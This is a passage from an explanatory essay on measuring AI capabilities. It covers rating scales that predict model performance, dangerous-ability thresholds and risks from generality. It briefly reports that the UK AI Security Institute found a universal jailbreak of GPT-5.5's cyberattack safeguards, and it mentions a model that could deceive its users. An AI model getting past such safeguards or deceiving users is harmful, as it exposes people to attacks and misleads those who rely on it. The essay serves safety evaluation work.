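The profiles also explain some contradictory claims about reasoning. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems, although the designers of both sets say they test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning was at level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the olympiad problems require about 4 or 5 on some scales. The ratings also showed that none of the 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of the abilities it was supposed to test without also requiring others. For example, a test of medical calculation mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant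 details in a long text.

The researchers compared their predictions with those of two programs that worked from the wording of the questions. The table gives the chance that a program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question.

| What the program had to predict | Ratings on the scales | Word statistics | Fine-tuned language model |
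|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The scales had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better as the tasks became less familiar. Their estimated chances of success were off by an average of only about four percentage points on the left-out benchmarks.

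Microsoft's article about the method, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks, but this appears to be the 0.88 figure for GPT-4o on the ranking measure, which applies to familiar tasks. The figure for left-out tasks was 0.85. Ordinary accuracy would also be a poor guide. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time without identifying any failures.

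Predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on left-out benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of very hard questions. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so the published scales are probably less informative about them until someone adds harder questions and higher levels. Nobody has yet checked the rule of thumb behind the levels against large samples of people, so a 4 in social knowledge may not be as demanding as a 4 in logic.

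In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 18 scales predicted almost as well as the full set, so evaluators may not need them all. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same ratings to pick smaller sets of test questions, which would make evaluation cheaper.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Safety policy can also work without deciding whether a model is AGI if it sets thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, as Google DeepMind's plan does. People who disagree about whether a model is generally intelligent may still agree that it can break into a company's network, and a rule can take effect at that point.

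Evaluating an AI system depends partly on having access to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and the safeguards meant to block them. Within six hours, experts found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had independent evidence of the danger but had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was fixed. A better benchmark would not have solved this lack of access. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar point about institutions, noting that the US Food and Drug Administration could run long experiments on food additives because it had the staff and money.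 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more countries now have government safety institutes, but that responsible-AI work as a whole is not keeping pace with deployment.

A score below the threshold can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness, so a model that fails a dangerous task may pass it with a better harness. Zhou and colleagues add that safety evaluators talk about capability "levels" without having defined a scale for them. The scales Zhou and colleagues developed might supply one, but they would first have to cover skills such as carrying out a long series of actions.

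### Risks that come from generality

The strongest objection to replacing AGI with narrower measurements is that some risks come from generality itself. A system with many skills can use them in untested situations or combine them in unexpected ways. Testing 20 skills separately does not test the 190 possible pairs or the 1,140 possible groups of three. Weidinger and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in medicine, where it is nearly impossible to foresee every side effect of a drug once doctors prescribe it for unapproved uses.

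Reynolds points out that we would expect a generally capable system to do well on tests in law, mathematics and coding, but we would expect the same of a system that only does well on short tasks in familiar formats. Adding more subjects does not distinguish the two, so testers have to vary the formats and conditions. Similarly, a model that fails every task on a list of dangerous tasks may be harmless, or dangerous in a way the list doesn't cover.

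The general scales partly answer this objection because they predict results on benchmarks the program never saw, which a list of separate tests cannot do. Testers could also have GPT-4o rate thousands of possible harmful tasks and look for those within a model's abilities, without running any of them. But someone still has to think of each task before GPT-4o can rate it.

The left-out benchmarks also resembled the other benchmarks more than the situations that worry people would. They were text questions with checkable answers, and the researchers had excluded tasks that need long answers or have several good ones. The results don't show that the predictions would hold for an agent working for days with real tools.

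The scales also measure what a system can do, not what it tends to do. For example, a model that can deceive its users may never try. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the method's co-authors, singles out an extension to such tendencies, or "propensities", as particularly exciting.

Monitoring after release can catch some uses that nobody foresaw, but Reynolds objects to learning whether a high-stakes system is safe by letting it cause harm. Some measure of general capability would therefore still be useful, even without a threshold for AGI. If a new model scored higher on many scales at once, its developers would have a reason to look for dangers beyond those already on their list before releasing it.
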